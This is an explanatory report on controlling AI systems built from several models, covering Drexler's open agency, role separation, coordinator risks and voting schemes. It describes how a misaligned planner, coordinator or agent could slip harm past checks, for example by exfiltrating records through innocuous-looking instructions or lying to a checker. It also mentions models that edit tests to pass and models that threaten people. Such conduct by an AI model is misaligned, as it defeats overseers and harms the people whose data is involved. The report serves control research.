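# Controlling AI systems built from several models, and whether the work can start now

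## One agent or many parts: the proposal and its background

A company that wants AI to do a large job, such as planning a factory, can have one AI system work out a plan and carry it out. It can also split the job among several systems. Some draft plans and others look for faults in them, then a person picks a plan, and further systems carry it out and report on progress. Some researchers favour the split for safety. They think a group of models with divided roles could stay under human control even if some of the models pursued goals nobody had asked for. The main proponent is K. Eric Drexler, an engineer who earlier worked on nanotechnology and who studied this question at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute.

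### Models, agents and control

An AI model is a program that has learned from data. Developers train it, which sets the numbers inside it, and it then returns an output (a paragraph, a picture, some code) for each input. An agent is a model that developers have connected to tools, such as a web browser or a company's databases, and run in a loop, so that its outputs become actions and the results come back to it as new inputs. Agents therefore directly affect the systems they connect to. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, releases of agents accelerated sharply in 2025, and their autonomy increased at the same time.

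*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) calls a system aligned to a party if it pursues the objectives that party intends, and misaligned if it pursues others. Control is people's ability to predict, steer and stop the system. A perfectly aligned system stays controllable, but a misaligned one may too if the safety measures around it are good enough. Similarly, requiring two signatures on a large transfer protects a bank whether or not the clerk is honest.

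In the rest of this report, a misaligned model is one that pursues, or would pursue if it could, goals that its developers and users do not want. This includes a model that behaves well only because it lacks the opportunity to do otherwise. A control technique is a measure people take to limit harm from a model, whether or not it is aligned.

### Why the single agent worries people

Around 1951 Alan Turing wrote that "we should have to expect the machines to take control". Drexler quotes this line near the start of his January 2025 essay, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, along with similar ones from the AI pioneers Marvin Minsky, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. All four imagine a contest between people and a machine, or machines acting as one.

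A system that pursues almost any objective hard enough will have reason to gather resources, keep itself running and resist interference, since each of these helps with nearly any goal. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. A unitary agent is a single system that holds the goal, makes the plan and carries it out. Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* (2023) describes what people usually assume about such an agent. Its goals and plans are internal, and the plans may be in a form nobody can read and are "in effect secret". The agent acts on them itself, perhaps against opposition. On these assumptions, humans face something powerful that may be deceiving them.

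The unitary agent is frightening because it holds the goal, the plan and the means of action, and nobody can see what passes between them. Much of the danger depends on this secrecy, because people could reject a bad plan if they read it before anything happened. A system that wrote a plan but had no means of acting on it would also need somebody else's help.

The likelihood of such an agent is disputed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control strictly: AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. It reports that expert opinion on the likelihood of this varies greatly, though models have shown more advanced planning and more ability to undermine oversight since January 2025. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 empirical studies of eight relevant properties, including strategic deception and self-preservation, and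 judged loss of control "weakly plausible", a rating of the evidence rather than a probability. Most of the studies used artificial settings, and none gave strong grounds for predicting behaviour in real use. The assessment is also old, covering models only up to mid-2025.

The more practical difficulty is that developers may not be able to tell whether a model is aligned. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), tests are becoming less able to distinguish a misaligned agent from an aligned one, while the leading companies delegate a growing share of their own AI research to agents. A misaligned agent doing that research could tamper with its successor's training data and so make a more capable system misaligned too. If tests cannot settle whether a model is aligned, a safeguard that works either way is very useful, and Drexler's proposal tries to provide one.

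### How the alternative developed

The idea is older than today's kind of AI. Drexler recalls that around 1990 he told Minsky, then chair of his doctoral committee, about a way to manage untrustworthy AI systems. Minsky told him to write it up, and Drexler mostly did so 25 years later.

Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, assumes a deliberately hard case in which AI systems can already improve other AI systems quickly, nobody understands what goes on inside them, commercial and other pressures ensure that people will use them anyway, and no full solution to the problem of dangerous agents is ready. He proposes first using the AI's skill at improving software to produce the smallest program that can still learn. (MDL stands for minimum description length, a measure of how much information it takes to write a program down.) Vocabulary, history and plans about the outside world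 take up space that learning does not need, so shrinking the program should remove most of them. Developers then teach copies of this nearly empty learner one narrow subject each, from material they have audited, and start each new task from the same saved state so that nothing carries over. Finally, they connect the specialists into a system broad enough to be useful.

Drexler wrote that these techniques "cannot ensure safety" by themselves, because someone could join harmless specialists into a system with dangerous abilities. He offered them as transitional measures, to give researchers more time to work on the underlying problem and perhaps to let them use very capable AI in that work.

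The better-known statement came four years later. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) collects documents that Drexler had circulated among safety researchers between 2016 and 2018, and proposes thinking of advanced AI as a growing collection of services. A service is a task that a system performs for a client, such as recognising an image or searching the web. Drexler's favourite example is translation, in which a system takes in a text, returns a text, and is then finished. Deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry, conceivably more than any human has, could improve its translations. But if developers optimise the system for quality and economy on that task, a scheme for changing the world would only waste computation. Translation is an episodic task, meaning that the system starts each job from a fixed state and carries no memory to the next. Drexler thinks a very wide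 range of valuable work can take this form.

The obvious reply is that a heap of separate services is not general intelligence. Drexler answers by including among the services the development of new ones:

- Advances in AI will allow developers to automate human tasks piece by piece.
- The parts of AI research that people still do are human tasks.
- So advances in AI will allow developers to automate AI research too, piece by piece.

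A collection that can produce a new service on request has general abilities, even if no single member does. AI could also improve very fast this way without any system rewriting itself, because one set of stable systems would build and test the next. He called this arrangement Comprehensive AI Services. Agents are optional products that a client might order, and progress does not depend on them.

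Drexler gives good reason to think that general ability does not require a unitary agent, but this does not show that developers will refrain from building one. He expects people to want AI systems that plan and act in the world, and he warns that advanced services could make dangerous agents easier to build. He leaves for further study the conditions under which a set of services might start to behave like an agent.

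OpenAI released GPT-2, an early large language model, within weeks of the 2019 report. Its successors did not look much like Drexler's specialists, because a single model with broad training could translate, write code and answer questions about chemistry. Two proposals called "open agency" followed. A researcher who publishes as davidad drafted the more mathematical one in December 2022. The draft, *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, separates learning a model of the world and people's wishes for it, planning with that model, and acting in real time. Safeguarded AI, a programme at the British research agency ARIA, has since replaced the draft, and davidad still regards the programme as an open agency architecture.

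Drexler's own version appeared in February 2023. He observed that people already use language models to generate proposals, prompting them for a variety of outputs and discarding most of them. In an open agency, some models propose plans, others criticise them, people choose among them, and other models act and monitor. He does not object to unitary agents for playing board games or driving cars, but proposes open agencies for jobs like developing a drug or deploying a communication system, which call for several skills over a long period.

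*Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler's restatement of January 2026, also claims that systems with many components have become dominant in the industry, as he had anticipated. The AI model Claude wrote the text by summarising two years of his essays, and Drexler edited it. The trend is partly encouraging for him, but the number of components matters less than what each is allowed to do. A product can contain many components and still leave one of them to set the plan and act on it. The Singapore document also records a rise in agents' autonomy, which is less encouraging for him.

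### Dividing roles

A decomposed system, in which separate models or programs do these jobs and pass results to one another, need not consist of weak models. The 2015 design relied on narrow specialists, but the 2023 design does not. Drexler writes that "division of labor does not imply division of competence", and that large models of any capability could fill any or all of the roles.

The same large model may fill several roles. Each component, meaning one model or program in one role, has its own instructions, inputs and permissions. Ordinary software, which developers call scaffolding, connects the components and determines what each receives. Often one component, the coordinator, divides the work among the others. The proposer and the critic, for example, can be two copies of one model, with the critic seeing only the finished proposal and having no power to act on it. This makes the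 scheme easy to set up, but when every component is highly capable, ignorance and incompetence offer little protection, so the separation has to come from how the components are connected. Copies of one model may also share blind spots or cooperate against their users, as later sections discuss.

Dividing roles differs from dividing a task into steps, although engineers commonly do both. The AI engineering system sketched in the 2015 report does both. It divides the task by breaking the requirements for an aircraft into structures, electronics and so on, and it divides the roles by having one component generate designs while another tests them in simulation. Either can be done without the other. A single agent could design the wings, then the fuel system, then the controls, and judge its own work at every stage. Or one component could design the whole aircraft in one step, a second could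 look for faults, and an engineer could decide whether to build it. Dividing the task reduces how much has to be checked at a time, and dividing the roles ensures that the checker did not produce the work.

### Three claims to test

Drexler's case for decomposition, and for working on it now, rests on three claims that can fail separately:

1. Structure can limit what a misaligned component does.
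2. Researchers can build the techniques and try them with present models.
3. What they learn will still hold for stronger models.

Drexler's claim about structure has become stronger. In 2023 he wrote that separate roles, small actions and greater transparency can make imperfect alignment techniques more effective and failures less catastrophic. By 2026 he was arguing that trustworthy results can come from the structure itself, without a guarantee that every component is reliable. The earlier claim is much easier to defend, because a system could satisfy it by catching half of the harmful proposals that would otherwise have gone through. That would be useful, but it would fall well short of the later claim.

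The claim that present models can serve for experiments seems, at first, the least controversial of the three. Drexler points out that people already use AI in roughly this way. A travel planner, for example, suggests itineraries, the user picks one, and the system makes the bookings. Capable components and the software to connect them are readily available. It is less clear that experiments with them will be informative, since a structure may look safe only because no component tried to bypass it.

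It is harder to judge whether the lessons will last. Drexler wrote of the 2023 proposal, "This article argues that the pattern scales". In 2019 he had reasoned that similar but simpler systems will come before advanced ones, and that small failures will usually come before large ones. But Uuk and colleagues caution that weak evidence of danger at current capability levels does not constrain what is plausible at higher ones. They were writing about risks, but the point also applies to safeguards, since a critic that catches every bad plan from a model of its own ability may miss those from a much stronger one.

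## Separating who proposes, chooses, acts and checks

Whether a system's structure can limit a misaligned component depends on what the designers separate. *Decomposing Agency*, by Owen Cotton-Barratt and Raymond Douglas (2024), names four features that agents generally have: goals, which are what the agent is trying to achieve; implementation capacity, the ability to act in the world; situational awareness, an understanding of whatever bears on the goals; and planning capacity, the ability to choose actions that further them. Someone who would like a cup of tea (a goal) has hands and legs (implementation capacity), knows where the kettle is (situational awareness), and works out that they should go downstairs and put it on (planning capacity).

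One person can have the goal, the understanding, the plan and the means of acting, but people often rely on others for some of these. A company that hires management consultants keeps the goal and the means of acting, while the consultants supply much of the understanding and the plan. An employee who builds a website to a brief supplies the means and some local planning, and may never learn why the company wants the site. In a system built from AI components, scaffolding passes the goal and the facts to the planner, and the plan to whatever will act on it.

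Cotton-Barratt and Douglas treat planning capacity as a function that takes in a description of a situation and a goal, and returns a description of an action. This definition doesn't require the planner to have goals of its own, just as a householder can work out how a burglar would get in without wishing to burgle anyone. But they warn that strong, general planning ability may be hard to build in practice without some goal getting in by accident, and that developers could put one in deliberately. A planner with a hidden goal would be difficult for any scheme of divided roles to handle.

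### A hospital moves its patient records

Suppose a hospital must move two million patient records from its old software to a new product. Its managers write down a goal: finish by the end of June, spend at most $2 million, never leave doctors without records for more than an hour, lose no allergy or prescription, and keep every record on the hospital's own computers. In *The Open Agency Model*, Drexler would have them enter this text as a prompt to several different models. If they change their minds in April, they enter a different text. He contrasts this with a goal-driven agent, which may resist changes to its goal.

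Drexler calls such an arrangement of roles a role architecture. For the hospital it might look like this:

| Role | Receives | Can do | Reports or hands on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers, setting the goal | Needs of staff, legal duties, the budget | Write and change the goal | The goal, with its limits |
| Planners (several models) | The goal, descriptions of both systems, invented sample records | Write text | Complete plans, with reasons |
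| Critics (several models) | The goal, the plans, the same descriptions | Write text | Faults, comparisons and open questions |
| Managers, choosing | The plans and the criticisms | Approve one, reject all, ask for changes | One approved plan |
| Acting agents | One step of the plan, and accounts that work only for that step | Copy, convert or load one batch of records | The finished batch and a log of what they did |
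| Monitors | The approved plan, the logs, both databases | Read everything, pause the transfer | Errors, spending and delays, direct to the managers |

A planner can write the six-month plan in one short session and then stop, so planning a long project is itself an episodic task.

The four features are now in different places. The managers hold the goal, the planners have planning capacity and a partial view of the situation, and the acting agents have the means. The separation is imperfect because good planning requires knowing how the old database really behaves, and finding that out is already a kind of action. The hospital could let planners send questions to a technician, which would be slower, or give them read access to the real records, which would be less safe.

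### What a misaligned occupant could still do

A planner can only write plans. It has no password and cannot access the records, so a misaligned planner can pursue its own aims only through a plan that managers approve and other components carry out. It might propose sending the records through an outside company's conversion service, which would leave copies there, or request an administrator's account "for maintenance" that nobody later closes. Such steps normally have to appear in the plan, because the agents carrying it out would not otherwise know to take them. Drexler makes this point in a footnote, where he says that the components that execute a plan must be able to read it as actions, and that people may be able to read it too, with caveats. He adds that poorly explained plans are good candidates for rejection.

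The caveats are large, however. The harmful step could be one line in a ten-thousand-line conversion program. A rule that favours well-explained plans also favours persuasive ones, and a capable planner with a hidden goal would be good at writing those.

A misaligned critic cannot add anything to a plan, but it could keep quiet about the outside conversion service, or find so many small faults in the sound plans that the managers pick the bad one. Either works only if the other critics fail to expose it. A later section covers how far to rely on them.

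People make the choice, so the danger at this step is mostly that they will rush or depend on whatever summary reaches them. They could also be malicious. A manager who wanted to sell patient data could write that into the goal, and the better the components did their jobs, the more they would help. Drexler accepts this in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, where he argues that even guaranteed good behaviour from AI would not be enough for safety, since the humans who deploy it may be incompetent, irresponsible or malicious.

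Only the acting agents can directly damage a record. If the agent loading the maternity ward's records is misaligned, it could corrupt them or copy them somewhere it should not. Drexler's design keeps actions incremental and limits each task's budget and time, so the damage should stop at one ward. The hospital can repair corrupted records if it has kept the old system running, but no later review can undo a leak.

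*Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) handles this difference sensibly in a worked industrial example. An agent investigates faults in equipment with battery cells, and a planner suggests possible causes, such as fast charging in hot weather having unbalanced the cells. The system tries commands in a simulator before sending them to the equipment. If the predicted risk is above a set limit, a supervising component authorises a reversible cut in power and raises an urgent ticket. The agent may execute only actions that people have approved in advance, within a narrow range. The hospital could similarly rehearse each batch on a copy of the database and require a manager's signature for anything irreversible, such as deleting the old records.

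A misaligned monitor could report that all is well when it is not. It could also raise false alarms and keep pausing the transfer, which is itself harmful in a hospital. Using more than one monitor helps with both problems. It also helps to let monitors give answers other than "passed". In the system that *Beyond Autonomy* (2026) describes, the component that checks results can also return "incomplete", "failed" or "uncertain". Another component then drafts a repair and keeps a list of approaches that have already failed.

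The last step is revision. If a monitor finds in the third week that the new software cuts off long lists of allergies, the managers pause the transfer and send the finding and the goal to the same planners or to others. Drexler regards this as an answer to the problem of corrigibility, or how to build an AI system that accepts correction. He argues that sensible plans include plans for revising them, so correction is part of the job and the system has nothing to resist.

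This seems right about a planner that only responds to prompts. A misaligned planner might still write a first plan that is hard to revise, for example by switching off the old software in week two to save on licences. So the critics and managers also have to check whether a plan can be corrected later.

### Keeping the roles apart

A table of permissions works only if the scaffolding enforces it. In *Beyond Autonomy*, the proposing, vetoing, executing and checking roles run as separate processes, and only one of them, a gateway, can affect anything outside the system. *Parallax* (2026) applies the same idea more strictly. The process that contains the language model cannot execute anything, and a second process checks each proposed action and performs those that pass. The precedent is OpenSSH, a widely used program for logging in to remote computers. In OpenSSH, a process with few privileges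 handles network traffic, where attacks are most likely, and a separate privileged process controls the logins.

Because the agent cannot execute anything itself, every harmful action it proposes has to pass a check before another process performs it, so the outcome depends on how good the check is. *Parallax* goes too far when it concludes that even a fully compromised agent cannot harm the computer it runs on. The agent can still propose a harmful action that passes the check, and the other process will then perform it.

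A sound check can also give the wrong answer if the component under review supplies the facts. Suppose the hospital has a rule that an agent may delete old records only after the new copies have passed inspection, and an agent asking for permission wrongly states that they have passed. The software would apply the rule correctly and still allow the agent to delete the records. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) identifies this weakness in its own separation of powers, and proposes that other components confirm the decisive facts or that the checker collect them itself. At the hospital, the software that controls deletion should count and compare the records in both databases and ignore what the agent claims about them.

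The rule that nobody should both propose and approve a sensitive operation is centuries older than computing, but *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) warns that it does not carry over to AI agents automatically. It cites an industry analysis that found the separation breaks down when agents can route approvals through one another. An agent may also try to reuse an approval it obtained earlier. In the hospital, an approval to export test records in March should not let an agent export real ones in May. The paper's own design has a planner, a gate that rules on each action, an executor that performs only what the gate has approved, and an independent auditor that reviews the record on a schedule.

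### The coordinator problem

The hospital's table leaves out the coordinator. If the approved plan is to move the wards one at a time, smallest first, somebody has to turn it into several hundred instructions, send each to the right agent, decide whether a result is good enough to go on, and tell the managers how the work is going. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* compares this division of work to a space programme, in which no single person understands everything and no unified agent controls the whole. In many AI systems, however, a coordinator comes fairly close to controlling the whole.

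*InconLens* (2026) describes centralised systems as among the most widely used designs in practice. In these systems, one central model breaks the request into goals, assigns them to specialised agents, monitors their progress, and decides whether to continue, change strategy or stop. Because one model plans, chooses and monitors, and the specialised agents act on its instructions, the system has much in common with a unitary agent.

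A misaligned coordinator could steal the hospital's maternity records without any passwords of its own, even if none of the other agents were misaligned. It could tell one agent to export the records as a backup, another to move backup archives to a certain address, and a third to clear old logs because the disk is filling up. Each instruction looks like routine maintenance, and each agent has the permissions for its own part. The coordinator would then write the weekly summary for the managers.

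*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) points out that agents in this design generally do not see the full task. Restricting what each agent sees is a good defence against a misaligned agent, but it also makes the others unlikely to notice a misaligned coordinator.

There is evidence that coordinators matter a great deal when the only problem is honest mistakes. *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (2026) traced failures in four kinds of system, for research, programming, web browsing and information retrieval, and found that the coordinator was the bottleneck. It usually lost track of the overall logic of a long task, while the tools were generally adequate. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorted records of failed runs and found 1,702 in which coordination caused the failure or made it worse. Of these, 1,379 involved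 a moderator, a supervisor, the hierarchy or the step that combines the answers. That number somewhat overstates the coordinator's role, because the largest part of it, 856 runs, involved groups that drifted or kept changing direction, which may not be any one component's fault. A smaller group of 219 runs is stronger evidence, because in those the final step produced the wrong answer although the agents had supplied the signals for a better one.

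According to *OrchestraBench* (2026), such failures also often go unnoticed in real use, because a task sent to the wrong component still comes back with a plausible answer. These studies are about mistakes, and a misaligned coordinator might behave quite differently. But a coordinator is well placed to do deliberate harm, because its errors can spread through the whole system and often go unnoticed.

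One remedy is to take as much of the job as possible away from a model. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes treating coordination (who delegates to whom, who decides when, how the answers combine) as a layer that engineers configure separately from the agents' own logic and their access to information. Engineers could then reason about how an arrangement will behave before they deploy it. The paper does not claim that any one arrangement is best everywhere.

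In the hospital, an ordinary program could hold the order of the wards and the list of which agent does what. That would remove most of the coordinator's discretion, but it would still need some because some ward will have kept its records in an unexpected format. For those cases, the managers can have a critic compare the coordinator's full set of instructions with the plan the managers approved. The managers should also get the monitors' reports directly, as in the table, so that they don't rely only on the coordinator's account of its own work.

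### Soares's objection

All this assumes that dividing the roles reduces the danger. Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley, argued in July 2022 that it would not. He was discussing Drexler's earlier idea of separate AI services. He presented Drexler's side through an imaginary "Eric" and warned readers that he might be misrepresenting the real Drexler.

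Soares argues that if developers split AI into separate services, either the services will lack the core of intelligence and be useless for the hardest problems, or one of them will have enough general intelligence to bring "a whole alignment problem" with it. He expects a system's abilities at some point to generalise suddenly to many new domains, while the good behaviour it learned in training generalises much less well. If that happens inside one service, the restrictions on it will have been designed for a weaker system. He also expects competitors with undivided systems to get there first, which would be a problem even if the restrictions held.

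The first half of the dilemma does not apply to the open agency that Drexler proposed the following year, because large models of any capability can fill its roles. The second half does apply, because although moving patient records may not require extraordinary intelligence, designing a new drug might, and most of that intelligence would be in the planners. A planner that can handle the chemistry, the regulations and the company's finances can probably also predict what the people reading its plan would like to hear.

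One of Drexler's two answers is that the planner may have no dangerous goals. He describes language models as systems that generate varied outputs rather than pursue goals, and *Framework for a Hypercapable World* argues that finishing an assignment on time and on budget gives a system no reason to gather power. Soares would be unlikely to accept this, since he doubts that anyone knows how to keep a very capable system pointed at any chosen goal. Drexler himself does not rely on it entirely. In another 2023 footnote, he notes that language models readily take on characters that act as agents, and that some of these have threatened people they perceived as enemies.

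His other answer is that people can discard a plan, whatever the planner's goals, as they already discard most language model output. If people choose better plans over those of a misaligned planner, it achieves nothing, however intelligent it is. On this view, Soares is right that one compartment may contain an unsolved alignment problem, but people can use the compartment without solving that problem first.

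This answer is good but incomplete. Judging a plan is often much easier than aligning a planner, especially when the managers can try the plan on a copy of the database and count the allergy records afterwards. They have to recognise whether this plan will do what they want for this hospital, whereas aligning the planner means getting it to pursue the right ends in every situation it may meet.

### When people cannot judge the plan

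Discarding plans helps only to the extent that reviewers can tell which ones are harmful. Suppose the planners produce twenty plans, four of them harmful. If reviewers spot two of the four and reject nothing else, two of the remaining eighteen are harmful, or one in nine. If they cannot tell the plans apart and discard half at random, the expected harmful share is still one in five. If every planner is misaligned and all twenty plans are harmful, spotting nineteen leaves the managers with the plan that was best at evading review, unless they are prepared to approve nothing.

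Choosing between plans also gives people less influence over what a plan contains than it may seem to. Picking one plan out of twenty conveys about 4.3 bits of information (the base-2 logarithm of 20), roughly as much as four yes-or-no answers. A five-thousand-word plan settles far more questions than that, and the planners settled the rest. Managers who send plans back with comments convey much more, so criticism and revision probably do more than choosing to keep a plan in line with their wishes.

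The managers could refuse any plan they do not understand. That would make them considerably safer, but they would lose the plans for which they most needed a planner smarter than themselves. They could instead ask AI critics to judge the plans, but the critics would need to be nearly as capable as the planner, and Soares's question about the planner would then apply to them too. Drexler would reply that several diverse critics with opposed jobs are much harder to corrupt than one planner. That may be true, but it is a claim about how critics behave, and the managers' right to discard plans does not establish it.

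People could also judge results instead of plans, by approving one small step at a time and checking what happened. This is enough for much of the hospital's work. If the first ward's allergy lists come out mangled, a nurse or a monitor will see it within days, and the old records are still there. But this does not help with harm that is invisible or permanent, like the copy left on an outside company's computers. Soares's objection still applies to plans that people can neither follow on paper nor safely try out in part. How many plans are like that depends a good deal on how finely people can divide the work into steps they can check.

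## Breaking a task into steps that can be checked

Nobody at the hospital could verify a six-month plan in one reading, but a nurse could easily check that one penicillin allergy had reached the new database intact, then check the next record. Factored cognition extends this approach to thinking in general. *Factored Cognition*, a tutorial from the non-profit research group Ought, defines it as breaking sophisticated reasoning tasks into many small and mostly independent ones. If the question is whether the plan is safe for patients, one worker might find out whether the old system stays available during the move, and another whether the backups include prescriptions. Someone else would combine their answers without reading the plan.

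Ought describes factored cognition as a central part of iterated distillation and amplification, an approach to alignment by the researcher Paul Christiano. A person answers a hard question by splitting it among several copies of an AI assistant (amplification). Developers then train a new assistant to give the same answer in one go (distillation), and the person uses copies of that assistant for harder questions. The hope is that the assistants become far more capable than the person, who still only has to split questions and judge small answers at each stage.

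Process supervision means judging each step of the work as well as the final result. It can catch bad work that produces a good-looking result. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) imagine an AI agent doing social science that calculates hundreds of statistics about small groups and reports whichever is most surprising. The finished paper might look fine. They also point out that AI systems trained on programming tasks often learn to edit the tests so that they always pass, and that some systems have gone on to behave dishonestly in unrelated settings. Somebody who looked at each step would see the edit. Process supervision depends on having steps that a judge can understand, and factored cognition is a way to produce them.

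### Ought's experiment with film reviews

Ought (2020) tested the idea with people instead of AI. An expert read a whole review by the film critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then argued for the claim, even if it was false, using subclaims and short quotes from the review. A second expert added quotes that counted against each step. Judges saw a single step, without the review or the rest of the argument, and estimated how likely that step was to hold. Ought accepted a claim only if every step in its argument passed.

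Ought's experiment had 49 arguments, 24 of them for true claims, and 2,722 judgments. Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With two-level arguments, Ought accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and only 1 of the 25 false ones, so 69% of its verdicts were right. This result is weaker than it sounds, because Ought picked the pass mark after seeing the judgments, and the best setting relied on roughly the most sceptical judge of each step. Another reasonable setting accepted 9 false claims and rejected 12 true ones, which is not much better than guessing. Judges disagreed widely about the same step.

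Judges overlooked missing evidence in eight of the nine false claims that got through. One argument was that a reviewer was glad to see a film's political message spread around the world even though China had banned the film. Its subclaims covered the film's politics and the reviewer's excitement that the film was spreading. Each seemed to support the argument, but the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The opposing expert could not point out the missing evidence because the rules allowed only quotes, and a quote cannot show that something is absent.

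Ought hoped to show that deeper arguments would improve accuracy, but the experiment could not establish that even two levels were better than one. The organisation later turned to building an AI research assistant. Because the experiment is old and its judges had little training, it is weak evidence of how well a current model would judge such steps. The missing evidence is a more lasting concern, since a judge who sees only one step cannot know what the other steps left out.

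### A million steps without an error

Later work has been much more successful where each step has a definite right answer. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, single models that had to write out all the moves did well with up to five or six disks but failed almost every time with more.

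The system, MAKER, makes every move a separate task. A model receives the rules, the current position, the previous move and a procedure for choosing the next one. It returns one move and the resulting position, and scaffolding passes both to the next call. Each call includes only the previous move, so a long record of earlier moves cannot confuse the model.

MAKER prompts a model for each move several times and counts the replies as votes. Voting stops when one answer leads every other by a fixed number of votes, k (3 in the main run). The system also discards replies that are badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Meyerson and colleagues had noticed that a model whose reasoning has gone wrong tends to write more, and the error rate rose from about 0.1% in shorter replies to around 10% in very long ones. Using gpt-4.1-mini, a small and cheap model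 even at the time, MAKER completed all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake.

### Why a few votes are enough

Suppose the model gives the right move with probability p, and otherwise always gives the same wrong move. This is the worst case, because wrong votes scattered over several moves would not all count toward the same one. Swapping the right and wrong votes in any sequence that ends with the right move k ahead gives a sequence that ends with the wrong move k ahead.

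The original sequence has k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1−p))^k times as likely as its mirror image. Since this is true of every such sequence, the odds that the right move wins the vote are (p/(1−p))^k to 1. As a probability, that is

P(step is right) = 1 / (1 + ((1−p)/p)^k)

and the chance of getting all s steps right is this number raised to the power s. For a model that is right 99% of the time, the 20-disk puzzle comes out as follows:

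| Lead needed (k) | Odds that a step is right | Expected wrong steps | Chance of no error at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | 99 to 1 | 10,486 | practically none |
| 2 | 9,801 to 1 | 107 | practically none |
| 3 | 970,299 to 1 | 1.08 | 34% |
| 4 | about 96 million to 1 | 0.01 | 99% |

Each extra vote of lead multiplies the odds by 99 but adds only about one call per step. The lead needed therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, which makes very long tasks feasible. The model in the actual run was right about 99.9% of the time, so k = 3 was enough. With that accuracy and that lead, the formula gives a 99.9% chance of a perfect solution.

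Voting would be impractical if the task weren't divided into single steps. If a model that gets each move right 99% of the time wrote out 1,000 moves in one reply, the reply would be entirely correct about once in 23,000 tries. The system would typically have to generate tens of thousands of replies before two correct ones agreed.

The hospital could convert its two million records in the same way, one record per task. With p = 0.99 and k = 4, it would have about a 98% chance of converting them all without a mistake.

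### Accidents and intentions

That figure assumes that errors are independent, meaning that a wrong vote on a record does not make the next vote on the same record more likely to be wrong. If a doctor in 1994 used an unusual abbreviation for a drug, the model may misread it every time, so asking again does not help. A later section covers such correlated errors. In the puzzle, the assumption held fairly well. Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on the same 10,000 sampled steps and found no step that it got wrong both times. But one step in the full run needed 18 votes. In sample replies for both wrong answers to that step, the model had read a peg upside down, mistaking the bottom disk for the top one.

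MAKER also needs someone to know beforehand how to divide the task. The steps in the Towers of Hanoi are obvious, and the prompt even contained a procedure that determines every move. Meyerson and colleagues say they wanted to test whether models can carry out a plan, not whether they can find one. In a small additional experiment, models split multiplications of two five-digit or two six-digit numbers into simpler problems themselves and voted on the splits. With enough votes, the system solved all the five-digit problems and about 95% of the six-digit ones. This is encouraging, although in arithmetic, too, everybody agrees on what a correct split looks like.

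Meyerson and colleagues suggest that breaking tasks into very small steps could also make AI safer, because each model call gets little information and can affect little, and collusion between calls would be harder. They did not test this. Their result shows reliability against accidental errors, which doesn't establish safety against a model that causes harm on purpose.

The formula shows why. Imagine a misaligned model that converts records honestly except when it recognises one politician's file, which it almost always falsifies. On that record, p might be 0.01 instead of 0.99. Voting with k = 3 would then select the false version with odds of 970,299 to 1, because all the voters are copies of the same model and share that tendency. Voting makes the model's usual answer on a step more likely to be selected, whether it is right or wrong. An average success rate of 99.9999% would not reveal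 the problem, and a misaligned model may need only one step to do harm. Small steps could still help by hiding the information the model would need to recognise its opportunity, but that protection comes from limiting what the model sees, not from the vote.

### Moving exact work into ordinary code

A short program can solve the Towers of Hanoi perfectly, without votes or a model. That doesn't matter when the puzzle is used to test models, but for a hospital such a program would be the obvious choice. *Decompose, Don't Expand* (Gowda, 2026) turns this into a general rule that ordinary code should handle the parts of a task that have an exact answer, and the model should handle only the rest.

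Gowda tried this in a program for editing three-dimensional scenes by typing requests. To carry out a request to make the wheels of a car larger, say, the system has to find the parts that are wheels, choose the operation (resizing) and work out the amount. At first, models did all of this themselves. Then code took over finding the parts and choosing the operation wherever the request was unambiguous, and passed its answers to the model as settled facts. Gowda tested nine models on 88 cases. These are the scores of the smallest model, with about half a billion parameters (the numbers that training sets), and of the best one, Claude Fable 5.1:

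| Part of the task | Smallest model, before and after | Best model, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the right parts | 5% → 91% | 68% → 91% |
| Choosing the operation | 9% → 86% | 100% → 86% |
| Splitting a request with several operations | 0% → 85% | 85% → 85% |
| Naming a part that has no label | 67% → 67% | 100% → 100% |

The tiny model improved greatly. Gowda emphasises that all the models scored almost the same on the parts done by code, but this was inevitable because the models no longer do those parts. The best model got worse at choosing the operation, because the code makes mistakes that the model had not made. Its overall score rose only from 89% to 90%, so the method did very little here to improve a strong model's answers.

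Using ordinary code for some steps looks better as a control technique, although Gowda did not test it as one. A misaligned model cannot falsify the result of a step that code performs. People can read the code, test it and keep it unchanged when they replace the model with a stronger one. This protects more firmly than voting, which still depends on the model's goals. If ordinary code at the hospital copies the structured fields and decides which records to delete, a misaligned model that interprets the doctors' free-text notes could still alter a dose in a note, but it could not delete a ward's records.

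The method works only on material that someone has already organized. In Gowda's system, a person had labelled the objects in the scene. The model still had to name any unlabelled object, and scores on that task depended on how good the model was. The evidence is also thin, covering one kind of software and only nine test cases for naming. Gowda expects the approach to suit file systems and databases, but does not claim that it works on unlabelled material such as images or musical phrasing.

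### When every step looks right

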